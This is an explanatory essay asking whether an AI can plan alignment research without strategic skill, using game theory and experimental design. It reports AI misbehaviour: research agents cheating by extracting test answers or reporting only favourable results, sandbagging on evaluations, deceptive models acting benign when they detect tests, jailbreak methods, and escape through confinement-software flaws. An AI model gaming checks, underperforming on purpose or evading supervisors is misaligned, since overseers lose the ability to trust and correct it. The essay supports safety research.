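# Can an AI plan research well without being good at strategy?

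## The question and the terms it needs

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. For example, some researchers look for training methods that make a model more honest, and others look for ways to tell when a model is being dishonest. People have done most of this work so far, but several AI developers hope to hand much of it to AI systems, which work faster than people and can run as thousands of copies.

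Research takes planning, and a system that plans well might use that skill against the people who run it, for example by hiding what it is doing or talking someone into lifting a restriction. Developers would like a system that is excellent at planning research but poor at outmanoeuvring people. Whether anyone can build one depends on whether a system can have the first skill without the second.

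### Why a developer would want one skill without the other

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) contains an early version of the hope. The company wanted to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. It expected that "narrower" AI, with human-level ability only in the relevant domains, would be enough, and that such systems would be easier to align than general-purpose ones. But OpenAI also listed as a limitation that even the weakest model able to contribute might already be too dangerous to use unless it was properly aligned first.

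The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues for trying anyway, mainly because safety work will probably fall behind if it still depends on human researchers, who are slow and few, while AI systems do much of the work of making AI more capable. Carlsmith aims for AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He grants that this work is riskier than most science in one respect, because it leads into subjects such as human psychology, game theory and computer security.

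Poor strategic skill in an AI would help guard against deliberate sabotage and attempts to manipulate staff or escape supervision, but it would not prevent unintentional errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that research agents with no intention of sabotage could still produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, because alignment research includes many tasks that lack clear standards of success and that people judge poorly.

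### The AI systems that would do the work

The most likely candidates are language models, which are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In pretraining, the first stage of development, the network learns to predict an enormous body of text, largely from the internet, and picks up all sorts of facts and skills. In 2022, OpenAI counted it as an advantage that language models come "preloaded" with knowledge about human values. Pretraining also teaches them a good deal about persuasion and deceit. Carlsmith points out that developers would have to depart substantially from standard pretraining to make a model with no exposure to psychology, game theory or computer security.

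Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

An agent, in the AI industry's sense, is a system that works towards a goal over many steps: software passes the model's output to tools such as a code editor, returns the results to the model, and repeats. (In writing about strategy the word is broader and covers anyone or anything that has aims and acts on them, people included.)

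By September 2026 OpenAI had a system that its *Research acceleration* (2026) calls an automated research intern. The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

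The limits of reinforcement learning may explain the gap. It has driven progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction. So the research planner that developers hope for does not fully exist yet. Present models are strong at carrying out research but weaker at directing it, and findings about them may not hold for a system that does both well.

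### The two skills

Strategic reasoning is planning that involves modeling other agents, anticipating their reactions and pursuing aims over a long period. For example, a negotiator reasons strategically by working out what the other side most fears, guessing how it will respond to a low offer, and spending three months preparing the right moment to make one.

Modelling other agents draws on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and aims to others and use these to predict their behaviour. For example, theory of mind lets someone expect a colleague who missed the announcement of a room change to walk to the old meeting room. Adversary modelling is the same skill applied to an opponent. It involves representing what the opponent wants, believes and will do in reply to one's own move.

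Research planning means choosing experiments, deciding which directions deserve effort, and revising both as results arrive. In most sciences, the planner has no opponent. A chemist choosing the next compound to test has to consider cost, error and the chance of learning nothing, but doesn't have to anticipate an adversary's moves.

Alignment research is different because its subject may be a system that deceives. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model behaves well only when it detects a test. To design an experiment that could reveal this, the researcher has to ask what such a model would notice, what it would infer, and how it would then behave. This reasoning is part of research planning because it informs the choice of experiment, but it can also fairly be described as adversary modelling. Modelling how AI systems deceive seems to belong to both research planning and strategy, so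 a developer who wants only one of the two skills has to decide how to handle the overlap.

How much adversary modelling the work takes may depend on the task. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude look for ways to correct ten alignment failures, including deception, in other models. Claude searched the literature, proposed a method and data, trained the model, tested the result and repeated the process. In one run on deception, it made more than 150 attempts on a small open model. Averaged over several runs, it closed 85% of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one. Six experienced safety researchers proposed methods that closed 20% on average, but they could not test and revise their ideas, and Anthropic is wary of comparing the results directly.

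This success may not have taken much insight into how a deceiver thinks. Public benchmarks supplied the score, and an agent that can try 150 things against a score can make a lot of progress by trial and error. Anthropic chose these failures partly because public benchmarks could score them, and contrasts them with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. Someone looking for a form of deception that no benchmark yet measures would probably have to think much harder about the deceiver.

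### Two views of how the skills are related

On the one-faculty view, strategic reasoning and research planning both use the same general ability, roughly the ability to find actions that bring about a chosen result in a complicated world. If this is right, training an AI to be excellent at planning research will also make it good at strategy, even if its developers don't intend that.

On the separability view, an AI can plan research well even if its social and strategic modelling is weak or absent. A system's skills depend on what its training rewards and what material it learns from, so it could get a lot of practice at choosing experiments and very little at outwitting people.

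Versions of both go back some years, and Ngo and Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, argued them out in a 2021 debate.

### Five senses of "separate"

Two people can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether the skills are separate, because the word has several meanings.

1. *By definition.* One can describe either skill without mentioning the other. Research planning and strategic reasoning mostly pass, with the modelling of deceptive AI as the disputed border. This takes no experiment to establish, and it tells us nothing about any actual mind.
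2. *Statistically.* Across a group of people, or a group of AI models, high scores on one skill do not go with high scores on the other. The opposite finding would be a strong correlation, perhaps with a general factor behind it, meaning a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many different tests.
3. *In training.* Practice at one skill leaves the other where it was. Researchers use the word transfer for a change in one skill that comes from training on another, so separation in training means little or no transfer.
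4. *In mechanism.* Different parts of a brain or a network do the work. The telling evidence is an injury, or an experimenter's intervention on a network, that destroys one skill and spares the other.
5. *In practice.* The skills are far enough apart for a given use. Here the use is alignment research under supervision, so the answer depends on how good the supervisors are as well as on the system.

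Evidence for or against separateness in one sense does not settle whether two abilities are separate in another. For example, two abilities can be correlated even if training one does not improve the other. Among children aged three to twelve, height and vocabulary rise together, but learning words does not make a child taller. Scores across AI models can mislead in the same way, because newer models have generally had more and better training of every kind and tend to improve at most things at once. The one-faculty view predicts a strong correlation between research and strategy scores, but general progress would produce one too.

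One system's success rates on two tasks cannot show whether the tasks require separate skills. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported OpenAI's estimate that its coding agents succeeded without human help in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems and in 25% when writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. Perhaps these are separate skills, or perhaps both tasks use the same general ability and writing that code is simply harder.

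Whether research planning and strategy share machinery inside a network also doesn't determine whether a developer can build an AI that is good at only the first. Even if the machinery were entirely separate, ordinary pretraining might still build both every time, leaving the developer with a capable strategist. Shared machinery, on the other hand, wouldn't necessarily prevent the developer from getting one skill without the other. Archers and orchestral violinists both depend on good eyesight, but many violinists are poor archers.

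The practical sense of the question is easiest to define with two thresholds. Let *R* be a system's research skill and *S* its strategic skill. The developer needs *R* to be above *r*, the level at which the research becomes worth having, and *S* to be below *s*, the level at which the system could get past its supervisors. The developer can succeed even if *R* and *S* are perfectly correlated, provided that systems reach *r* before they reach *s*, and can fail even if the correlation is zero, if every system in the group is already beyond *s*. Because *s* depends on the supervisors, better security can raise it and so widen the gap without any change to the AI.

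The developer also needs an AI that is strong at research and weak at strategy. Psychologists call this a dissociation, a case in which one skill is strong and the other weak, or in which one changes and the other does not. The reverse dissociation, strong strategy with weak research, would not help in a laboratory. Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of causing humans to lose control would also be capable of alignment research at the level of top experts. If that is right, any system that passes *s* can also pass *r*. It would still be an open question whether there is a period, long or short, in which systems have passed only *r*.

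### Lacking a skill and declining to use it

A system can also look like a poor strategist without being one. It lacks a capability if it cannot do something even with good instructions, suitable tools and some extra training. If it can do the thing but doesn't, the cause is its disposition, meaning what it tends to do. An observer may be unable to tell which is the case, just as someone on a beach cannot tell whether a person is staying out of the water because they can't swim or because they promised not to go in.

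For the developer the difference matters a great deal. A system without strategic skill cannot outmanoeuvre its supervisors whatever its aims turn out to be. A system that has the skill, plus a trained habit of leaving it alone, is safe for as long as the habit lasts, and the habit has to last in situations that nobody thought of during training. (Lacking a skill is not permanent either. Further training or a new tool may supply what was missing.)

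The same distinction affects how much anyone can trust a test. Carlsmith discusses sandbagging, in which an AI system with hidden aims withholds good research that it could produce. A system could do the same in a test of strategy, and that would be worse, because developers who want a poor strategist would take the low score as good news. A confusing prompt or a missing tool can also produce a low score. Evaluators therefore rely on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or training to bring out a model's best performance. A low score after a determined attempt at elicitation is decent evidence that the skill is missing, and much stronger evidence than a low score on a first try.

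Anthropic ran into a small version of the problem in its experiment on alignment failures. The company already knew that Claude could cheat at such research, for example by extracting the test answers from a remote server or by reporting only the favourable results. Another model read about 1,600 transcripts from the research agents and found attempts to cheat in 39 (2.4%). Someone who read ten transcripts at random would most likely have seen no cheating, and could easily have concluded that the agents were unable to cheat.

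## Defining the two kinds of planning so that they can be told apart

To look for one skill without the other, we need definitions precise enough to classify a given piece of planning as research planning or strategy. The hard case is designing a test for a deceptive AI, which seems to require both skills. Mathematics helps because it treats the two kinds of planning in separate theories. The statistical theory of choosing experiments covers planning in a world that is unknown but does not try to help or hinder the experimenter, while game theory covers planners who face each other.

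### Crusoe's island and Wiener's devils

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used Robinson Crusoe to explain the difference in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the founding book of game theory. Alone on an island, Crusoe has to satisfy his wants as fully as possible with the goods he has. He controls everything that matters except for things like the weather, which follow statistical laws and so can be handled with probabilities. The book calls this an "ordinary maximum problem", which may be very difficult, but only because of the calculation involved.

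A trader in an economy also wants the best result, but the result depends partly on what other people do, and everyone acts on expectations about the others. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered this a difference in kind. Acquiring a thousand more goods would only make Crusoe's problem longer, whereas a second person on the island would make it a different sort of problem.

They also argued that the trader cannot treat other people like the weather, because other people reason too, and no method can be right unless it tries to understand their reasoning. This goes too far if it means nobody can put a probability on an opponent's next move, since poker players do that all the time. But a record of past moves is a poor basis for that probability, because the opponent may depart from the record as soon as someone relies on it.

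The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the same distinction in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), where he asked which of two devils scientists face when they fight disorder. A Manichaean devil, named after a religion in which good and evil are rival powers, is a real opponent that bluffs, hides its policy, and changes that policy if we begin to work it out. An Augustinian devil, named after the theologian for whom evil was only the absence of good, has no will of its own. Finding out how it works may take all our effort, but it won't change once we know.

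Wiener thought nature was Augustinian, and that this affects how people work. A physicist can fail for months and then succeed, because nature doesn't prepare a defence in the meantime, while a chess player can lose the game through one careless move. He also thought the two habits of mind interfere with each other. A scientist who thinks like a detective wastes effort looking for tricks that nobody is playing, and one who expects no deception is easily fooled in war and politics. This is close to the separability view, though Wiener's evidence was mostly personal: he got good results in science but played chess carelessly.

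The book allows for exceptions. Patients with hysteria may perform for an audience, and a germ that medicine seems to have beaten may mutate. An AI that behaves well only when it detects a test looks like another exception.

### What an experiment is worth

In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring an experiment's value by how much uncertainty it is expected to remove. He took the measure of uncertainty from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, and he meant his proposal for cases where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

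Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits. If something has probability *p* of being true, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit at even odds and zero when the answer is certain. Expected information gain is the entropy before the experiment minus the average entropy afterwards:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(d) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,H[p(\theta \mid y, d)]\,\big]$$

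Here θ is what the experimenter wants to know, *d* is the design of the experiment and *y* is its result. The average covers every possible result, weighted by how likely it is. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) explains that to calculate this average, the experimenter needs a prior (the probabilities assigned to θ beforehand) and a way to simulate the results that each possible θ would produce.

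Suppose a model is equally likely to be deceptive or benign, and two tests are available that require the same resources. Test A is positive 90% of the time if the model is deceptive and 10% of the time if it is benign. A positive result raises the probability of deception from 50% to 90%, and a negative one lowers it to 10%. Either result reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits of information. Test B is positive 70% of the time if the model is deceptive and 30% of the time if it is benign. It leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty, a gain of only 0.12 bits, so the experimenter should choose A.

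But suppose a deceptive model recognizes test A three times in four, and then acts exactly as a benign model would. It now tests positive in only 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30% of cases. Most results will be negative, and a negative result lowers the probability of deception only from 50% to 44%. The expected gain from A falls to 0.05 bits. If deceptive models never recognize B, it is now the better test. (The two are level when deceptive models recognize A about 56% of the time.)

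An experimenter who did not know that models could recognize A would, after a negative result, put the probability of deception at 10% when it should be 44%. Rainforth and colleagues warn about this kind of failure. The method accounts for uncertainty within the experimenter's assumptions but not for the chance that those assumptions are wrong, and it sometimes keeps repeating similar experiments and collects poor data.

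The example is about deception, but nobody in it has reasoned strategically. The experimenter learned that A often fails, put the failure rate into the formula and switched to B, as a chemist would with an unreliable reagent. Statisticians call a quantity like this a nuisance parameter because the calculation needs it but learning it isn't the aim. A researcher could measure the recognition rate by training some models to deceive and counting how often they notice the test, without knowing what such a model wants or what it thinks the researcher will do next.

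The problem becomes strategic only when the recognition rate responds to the experimenter's choice. Rainforth and colleagues mention that the prior is usually assumed to be independent of the design. That assumption holds for a compound, whose melting point doesn't change because a chemist decides to measure it, but it may be false when there is an opponent.

### Planning several experiments ahead

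The working definition of strategic reasoning also mentions pursuing aims over a long period. Good research needs long planning horizons too, so a long horizon doesn't distinguish strategic planning from research planning. A developer who trained away long-range plans would also remove plans that research needs.

A simple way to plan a series of experiments is to run the experiment with the highest expected information gain, update the probabilities, and repeat. Statisticians call this greedy or myopic design. It can miss the best series, because an experiment that yields little information on its own may make later ones much more informative.

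For example, suppose the experimenter can test the suspect model only once, and considers it equally likely that deceptive models recognize test A three times in four or never. The experimenter could first calibrate A by trying it on other models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive. Suppose this settles the recognition rate. Calibration alone gives no information about the suspect, so a greedy planner skips it and runs A immediately, for an expected gain of 0.21 bits. A planner who calibrates first can then run A if deceptive models never recognize it and B if they often do, for an expected gain of 0.32 bits. Running A first and calibrating afterwards, to help interpret the result, raises the expected gain to only 0.29 bits.

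To find plans like this, the planner has to account for the later effects of each choice, as Huan and Marzouk argue in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (2016). The usual method is to search over belief states, much as a chess program searches over board positions. A belief state is a complete set of current probabilities for whatever is unknown. Each possible result of an experiment leads to a new belief state, and the planner can calculate in advance how likely each result is. It looks for a policy, a rule that picks the next experiment based on the results so far, that gives the highest total gain.

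This is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard mathematical model of planning with only imperfect observations of the true state of the world. *A Comparative Tutorial of Bayesian Sequential Design and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version in which the hidden quantity takes its value at the start and the planner then has to learn about it. Including the planner's beliefs in the state lets ordinary planning methods handle the problem. Rainforth and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can also be used, with information gain as the reward, and that policies learned in advance have chosen better experiments than greedy methods.

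The planner doesn't even have to fix the horizon beforehand. In *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025), the planner decides before each experiment whether to continue, so the length of the programme depends on the results.

A research programme can therefore run for years without an opponent, but some purely strategic problems last only a moment. A goalkeeper facing a penalty kick has a very short planning horizon and still has to guess what the kicker expects. So a developer who shortened an AI's planning horizon to make it worse at scheming would probably also make it a worse researcher, one that skips the calibration.

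### When the subject responds

Go back to the two tests, and suppose a deceptive model can watch for A or for B, but not both. It has to choose before it knows which test is coming. If it has chosen correctly, it recognizes the test three times in four and acts benign. Otherwise it suspects nothing. If the experimenter knows which test it is watching for, the expected gains in bits are:

| | Model watches for A | Model watches for B |
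|---|---|---|
| Experimenter runs A | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Experimenter runs B | 0.12 | 0.01 |

A best response is the action that gets a planner the most, given what it expects the others to do. If the experimenter expects the model to watch for A, the best response is to run B. If the model expects that and its goal is to reveal as little as possible, its best response is to watch for B, and the experimenter's best response is then to go back to A. This cycle never ends, because whatever one side settles on gives the other a reason to switch.

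An equilibrium (often called a Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies in which no side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. In this game's equilibrium, both sides have to randomize. The deceptive model watches for A about five times in six, and the experimenter runs A about one time in three. Whichever test the experimenter runs yields about 0.09 bits.

The experimenter gets about a quarter less than the 0.12 bits that B was worth when the recognition rate was fixed. That isn't a huge loss, but the calculation is of a different kind, because the experimenter can't measure the recognition rate before choosing a test. The rate depends on how often the model expects to meet A. At equilibrium, a deceptive model recognizes A about 63% of the time it comes up, and that figure would rise if the experimenter ran A more often and the model noticed.

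Something can respond to experimenters' choices without being an opponent, though. Suppose AI companies publish descriptions of the tests they use most, and later models learn about those tests in pretraining and recognize them more often. The experimenters' choices change the recognition rate, but possibly by a steady rule that they can measure and plan around, like wear on an instrument. Wiener's mutating germ is probably a similar case. An opponent is harder to deal with because it may change the rule once it expects someone to exploit that rule.

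Equilibrium has weaknesses as a guide to action. A game may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and an equilibrium doesn't help a planner who thinks the other side won't follow it. Equilibrium also assumes that each side has correct beliefs about the other. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025) suggests this assumption may be wrong when players meet for the first time and have few precedents to learn from. A laboratory's first encounter with a new kind of deceptive model could well be such a case.

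Level-*k* models drop the assumption. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others at all. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and makes the best response, a level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. In the standard example, everybody picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. In the tutorial *Level-k thinking and cognitive hierarchy*, level-0 players choose at random and average 50, so level 1 picks 33.3 and level 2 picks 22.2. Higher levels get closer to 0, which is the equilibrium. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) reports that such models often predict people's first moves in a game better than equilibrium does.

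In the game with two tests, a level-0 experimenter runs A because it would yield more bits if there were no deceiver. A level-1 deceiver watches for A, so a level-2 experimenter runs B. A level-3 deceiver then watches for B, so a level-4 experimenter runs A again. Someone who sees an AI choose A therefore can't tell whether it ignored the deceiver or thought about it at great length. To find out, they would have to change what the deceiver expects and see whether the AI's choice changes too.

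### Planning with a model of the other planner

Level-*k* models describe how deeply a player thinks, but in their simple form they leave out learning over time. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) combined the two in the interactive POMDP, which extends the POMDP by adding the other agent, including its beliefs, to the planner's model of the world.

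One example of planning against nature is a game with two doors. Behind one is a prize worth 10 points, and behind the other is a tiger. A player who opens the tiger's door loses 100 points. On each turn, the player can open a door or give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. After one growl, opening the other door would still lose 6.5 points on average. Two growls from the same side raise the player's confidence to 97%, and opening the other door would then gain about 6.7 points on average. Listening is an experiment. If the game lasted only one turn, it would be useless, because the player could not act on the result.

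Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi then added a second player, who can also listen and open doors. Whenever anyone opens a door, the game places the tiger at random again. The first player can hear doors creak, with 90% accuracy. An ordinary POMDP can't model another player's thinking, so it treats the second player as noise, a fixed chance that the tiger has moved. Two matching growls are now weaker evidence, because the tiger may have moved between them. Since the chance is fixed, the planner can't learn anything about the second player's habits, however long they play.

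An interactive POMDP replaces this fixed chance with a set of possible models of the second player. Some can be simple, such as a player who acts at random. Others give the player beliefs, preferences and the ability to choose well. After each turn, the planner uses these models to estimate what the second player did, what that player heard as a result, and how that player's beliefs changed. It then uses its own observations to revise its beliefs about both the game and the second player. In the tiger game, the planner can infer that the second player has probably heard two growls and is about to open a door.

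The second player's beliefs may include beliefs about the first player, which may include beliefs about the second, and so on without end. Nobody can compute this series exactly, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut it off at a chosen depth, called the strategy level. A level-0 planner is an ordinary POMDP planner that treats everyone else as noise. A level-1 planner models other players as level-0 planners, and each further level adds one more layer. A planner can still lose to an opponent who thinks more deeply than its models allow. Choosing a very high level doesn't solve this, because a perfect planner would have to model an opponent who is modelling it, and this self-reference makes perfect planning impossible.

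Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent can directly observe or directly change what is in another's mind. Those assumptions hold between people, such as poker players, but may not hold between an AI system and its developers. A developer can retrain the system, and can examine its internal workings with at least some success.

Both kinds of planning use mostly the same methods. Planners for ordinary and interactive POMDPs search over possible actions, update beliefs by Bayes' rule and put a value on outcomes, over either a finite or an infinite horizon. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi proved that a standard method of solving POMDPs, which improves its estimate of each belief state's value step by step, also works on interactive ones of finite depth. Solving an interactive POMDP amounts to solving many ordinary ones. If the planner considers up to *M* models at each level and has strategy level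 *l*, the number is on the order of *M* to the power *l*. With ten models and three levels, that is about a thousand ordinary POMDPs.

This gives some support to the one-faculty view, because an excellent research planner would already have the planning ability that strategy needs. It might still lack models of other agents, and on the separability view, research on a subject that doesn't respond to the planner would give it little practice in building them. An AI without such models could still treat people's behavior as noise and learn by observation how often a supervisor checks the logs, as the experimenter learned how often models recognize test A, but it would go wrong when the supervisor began to anticipate its actions.

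## Listing what alignment research demands of a planner

An AI could plan research without modelling other agents if the research didn't require it, but whether alignment research does is disputed. In a 2023 interview, Eliezer Yudkowsky called alignment a nightmare application for AI, partly because it involves so many dangerous domains. He argued that an AI trying to solve alignment has to understand AI design, game theory, computer security and the many ways an AI system could go wrong, and that a language model would also be very good at human psychology because it is trained to predict what people will write next. By contrast, he said, an AI that looks for ways to make people smarter needs to understand only biology. He preferred that use of AI, though he thought it would probably be fatal too.

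Examining alignment research task by task is more informative about how much strategic reasoning it takes than listing its domains, because someone can know game theory without ever planning against an opponent. For each task, we can ask whether the planner has to model another mind, anticipate replies to its own choices, or plan far ahead. The first two are distinctive of strategy, but ordinary research often requires planning far ahead too.

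| Task | Model of another mind? | Anticipating replies? | Long horizon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next experiment | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Allocating compute | Rarely | Only if others compete for it | Yes |
| Dropping a failing direction | No | No | Yes |
| Formalizing a vague worry | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Designing tests for deception | Yes | Yes, if the model adapts to the tests | Sometimes |
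| Securing a design against attack | For some attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Persuading colleagues of a result | Yes | Yes | Seldom |

### Choosing experiments, allocating compute and dropping ideas

When researchers compare two ways of training a model to be honest, they have to estimate what each run would cost and how much they would learn from it. They usually don't have to consider what the model expects them to do. Even in the example with two tests for deception, the experimenter needed only a measured failure rate until the deceptive model began to adapt.

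AI agents can already do much of this planning. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This problem stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The researchers scored each method by how much of the performance gap it closed between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

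In development runs, the agents did better when they organized the work themselves. When the researchers imposed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents rushed from an untested idea into full training, but without one they first ran quick, small experiments to check the assumption that the idea depended on. This kind of planning is like calibrating a test before using it, and it involves no opponent.

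Before dropping a failing direction, a planner has to work out whether the idea is bad or was just badly carried out. A search procedure that looks only at scores may give up on a direction after one bad result. Wen and colleagues point out that an agent can read the training logs, see that training became unstable, correct the settings and try again. Agents can also change course when another approach works better. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on ten alignment failures. The agents working on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) began by training on example answers, then switched to training on pairs of better and worse answers once that scored higher.

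Allocating compute, the processing time that experiments use, requires planning further ahead, because a large run for one project may delay another by weeks. The agents had little chance to practise this, because Chen and colleagues gave every method about 30 minutes of training on one chip, which let the agents try hundreds of ideas. The researchers expect that some harder failures will appear only in tasks that last for days, and that agents will then need ways to predict which experiments are worth running and when to stop one early. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* lists dividing resources between research directions as an important task that people judge badly. It is hard mostly because planners are uncertain which directions will matter, but in a real laboratory they may also have to bargain with colleagues who want the same chips.

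### Formalizing a worry and testing for deception

Formalizing means turning a vague worry into a question precise enough to investigate. David Demitri Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, gives the example of deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Someone would have to define it precisely enough to write a test and be confident that the test measures the right thing. Africa considers this work the main bottleneck in alignment research. In March 2026, he expected AI to help by suggesting formalizations, perhaps twenty at a time. He thought people would still have to judge which one captured the worry for at least the next 18 months.

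Whether this takes theory of mind depends on which model behavior is the concern. Chen and colleagues define hallucination as making claims that a provided source does not support, and a checker can apply that definition by comparing two texts. They define deception as stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false, so testing for it requires deciding what the model knows. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) likewise write in *TASTE* that detecting deception depends on accurately attributing beliefs and intentions to models, which they describe as difficult.

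The designer of a test for deception also has to consider what the tested model can notice. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes how a research agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model can read the name, a mistake a person probably wouldn't make. A laboratory could make a rule about file names, but models also pick up subtler clues, such as who wrote a text, and rules for known leaks won't cover new ones. An AI with a poor grasp of other minds would probably make more of these mistakes. If so, the weakness that developers hope for would make the AI worse at one of the most important parts of the research.

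Feedback can make up for some of this. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent at Meta that built benchmarks. Other models attempted the tasks, and an AI judge reviewed the tasks' quality. In one case the judge reported that the agent had left answers in files that were supposed to contain only neutral evidence. An agent can repair a leak like that without having foreseen it. But an agent testing a deceptive model may get no such report, because a model that recognizes the test and behaves well looks just like an honest one.

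### Securing a design against attack

One argument from online debate about Yudkowsky's views concludes that an AI able to solve alignment must also be able to deceive. A safe AI has to be secure, or an attacker could take it over and change what it does. Designing a secure system requires thinking like an attacker. According to the argument, an AI that could do this at a superhuman level would also be superhuman at deception.

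Each step is open to question. Quintin Pope, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, disputes the comparison with security. When developers train an AI to have good values, he argues, there is usually no opponent searching for flaws in their method. A commenter on the essay thought that computer security differs from ordinary software engineering in that the system is "thinking back", and that anyone proposing an alignment method should ask what happens if the AI thinks about it. Pope's point seems right for a model that cannot recognize or resist its training, but the commenter's concern applies once a model can do both. Developers could also separate the two jobs by asking an AI first for an aligned design and then for a secure version of it, if there is time before anyone attacks.

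Thinking like an attacker doesn't always require modelling a mind, either. The jailbreak benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used disguise harmful requests by adding a string of characters, asking the model to play a role, or rewording the request. A program can find effective strings by trial and error, without modelling anyone's beliefs. Role-play and rewording are closer to the tricks people use on each other. Human attackers also change their methods as defences improve, so whoever defends a system for years has to anticipate those changes.

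The reply to the last step is that skill in security does not come with the social knowledge needed to deceive people. Some security researchers are excellent at finding flaws in software but not at reading or misleading people. The person who made this reply conceded that a sufficiently intelligent system might have both skills, but did not know how intelligent it would have to be.

This shows that an AI could, in principle, think like an attacker without being good at deceiving people. It is less reassuring about current AI, because language models learn a great deal about people in pretraining. A system could also get past its supervisors without deceiving anyone, by finding flaws in the software that confines it.

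### Persuading colleagues

A researcher who wants colleagues to accept a result has to know what they already believe, which objections they will raise and what evidence would satisfy them. Of the seven tasks, persuading colleagues is the most like negotiation, and it gives an AI influence over the people who are supposed to check its work.

That influence can be strong even if the AI is honest. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to adopt or discontinue a policy. For four choices in the analysis, and for the recommendation, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. On the four analytical choices, the specialists went with the agent 86% of the time,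 compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Some specialists may have gone along because either option was reasonable. Even so, the agent settled most of the analysis without a long-range plan or false statements. An AI that was poor at strategy but argued well could have the same effect.

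Training may make agents more persuasive even if nobody intends it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that training research agents on human approval favours work that looks correct to human judges, so the remaining errors tend to be ones reviewers miss. A laboratory can at least limit agents' opportunities to persuade. Chen and colleagues made each agent write a short paper about its method before seeing any results, then froze the text so the agent couldn't adjust its reasoning to fit the outcome.

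### Where the demand is lightest

Carlsmith divides research into three types by how people evaluate it. In metric-driven work, which he calls "number-go-up", they check whether a clear numerical measure improved. In normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes, or whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, they can't rely on experiments or proofs, so they have to judge the reasoning by thinking about it, as philosophers do. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because experiments could test it. He thinks much alignment research is normal science but some of it is conceptual.

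This is also a fair guide to how much strategic reasoning the work demands. Metric-driven work demands the least, because a planner can improve a score without knowing what the evaluators think. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that people could give such tasks even to AI systems they don't trust, since anyone can check the result. In normal science, the planner has to convince people that an experiment shows what it seems to show, but they can repeat the experiment. In conceptual research, people often have little except argument to judge by, so a planner depends much more on knowing what others find convincing. Yudkowsky gave the example of his own disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. He said that both of them were honest and that after ten years onlookers still couldn't work out which of them to believe.

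Few projects are metric-driven from start to finish, because somebody has to design the metric. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) groups benchmark design with conceptual research, although it is currently closely tied to experimental work and is often the hardest part of that work. Even an automated search for bad behaviour in a model involves judgement about which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results.

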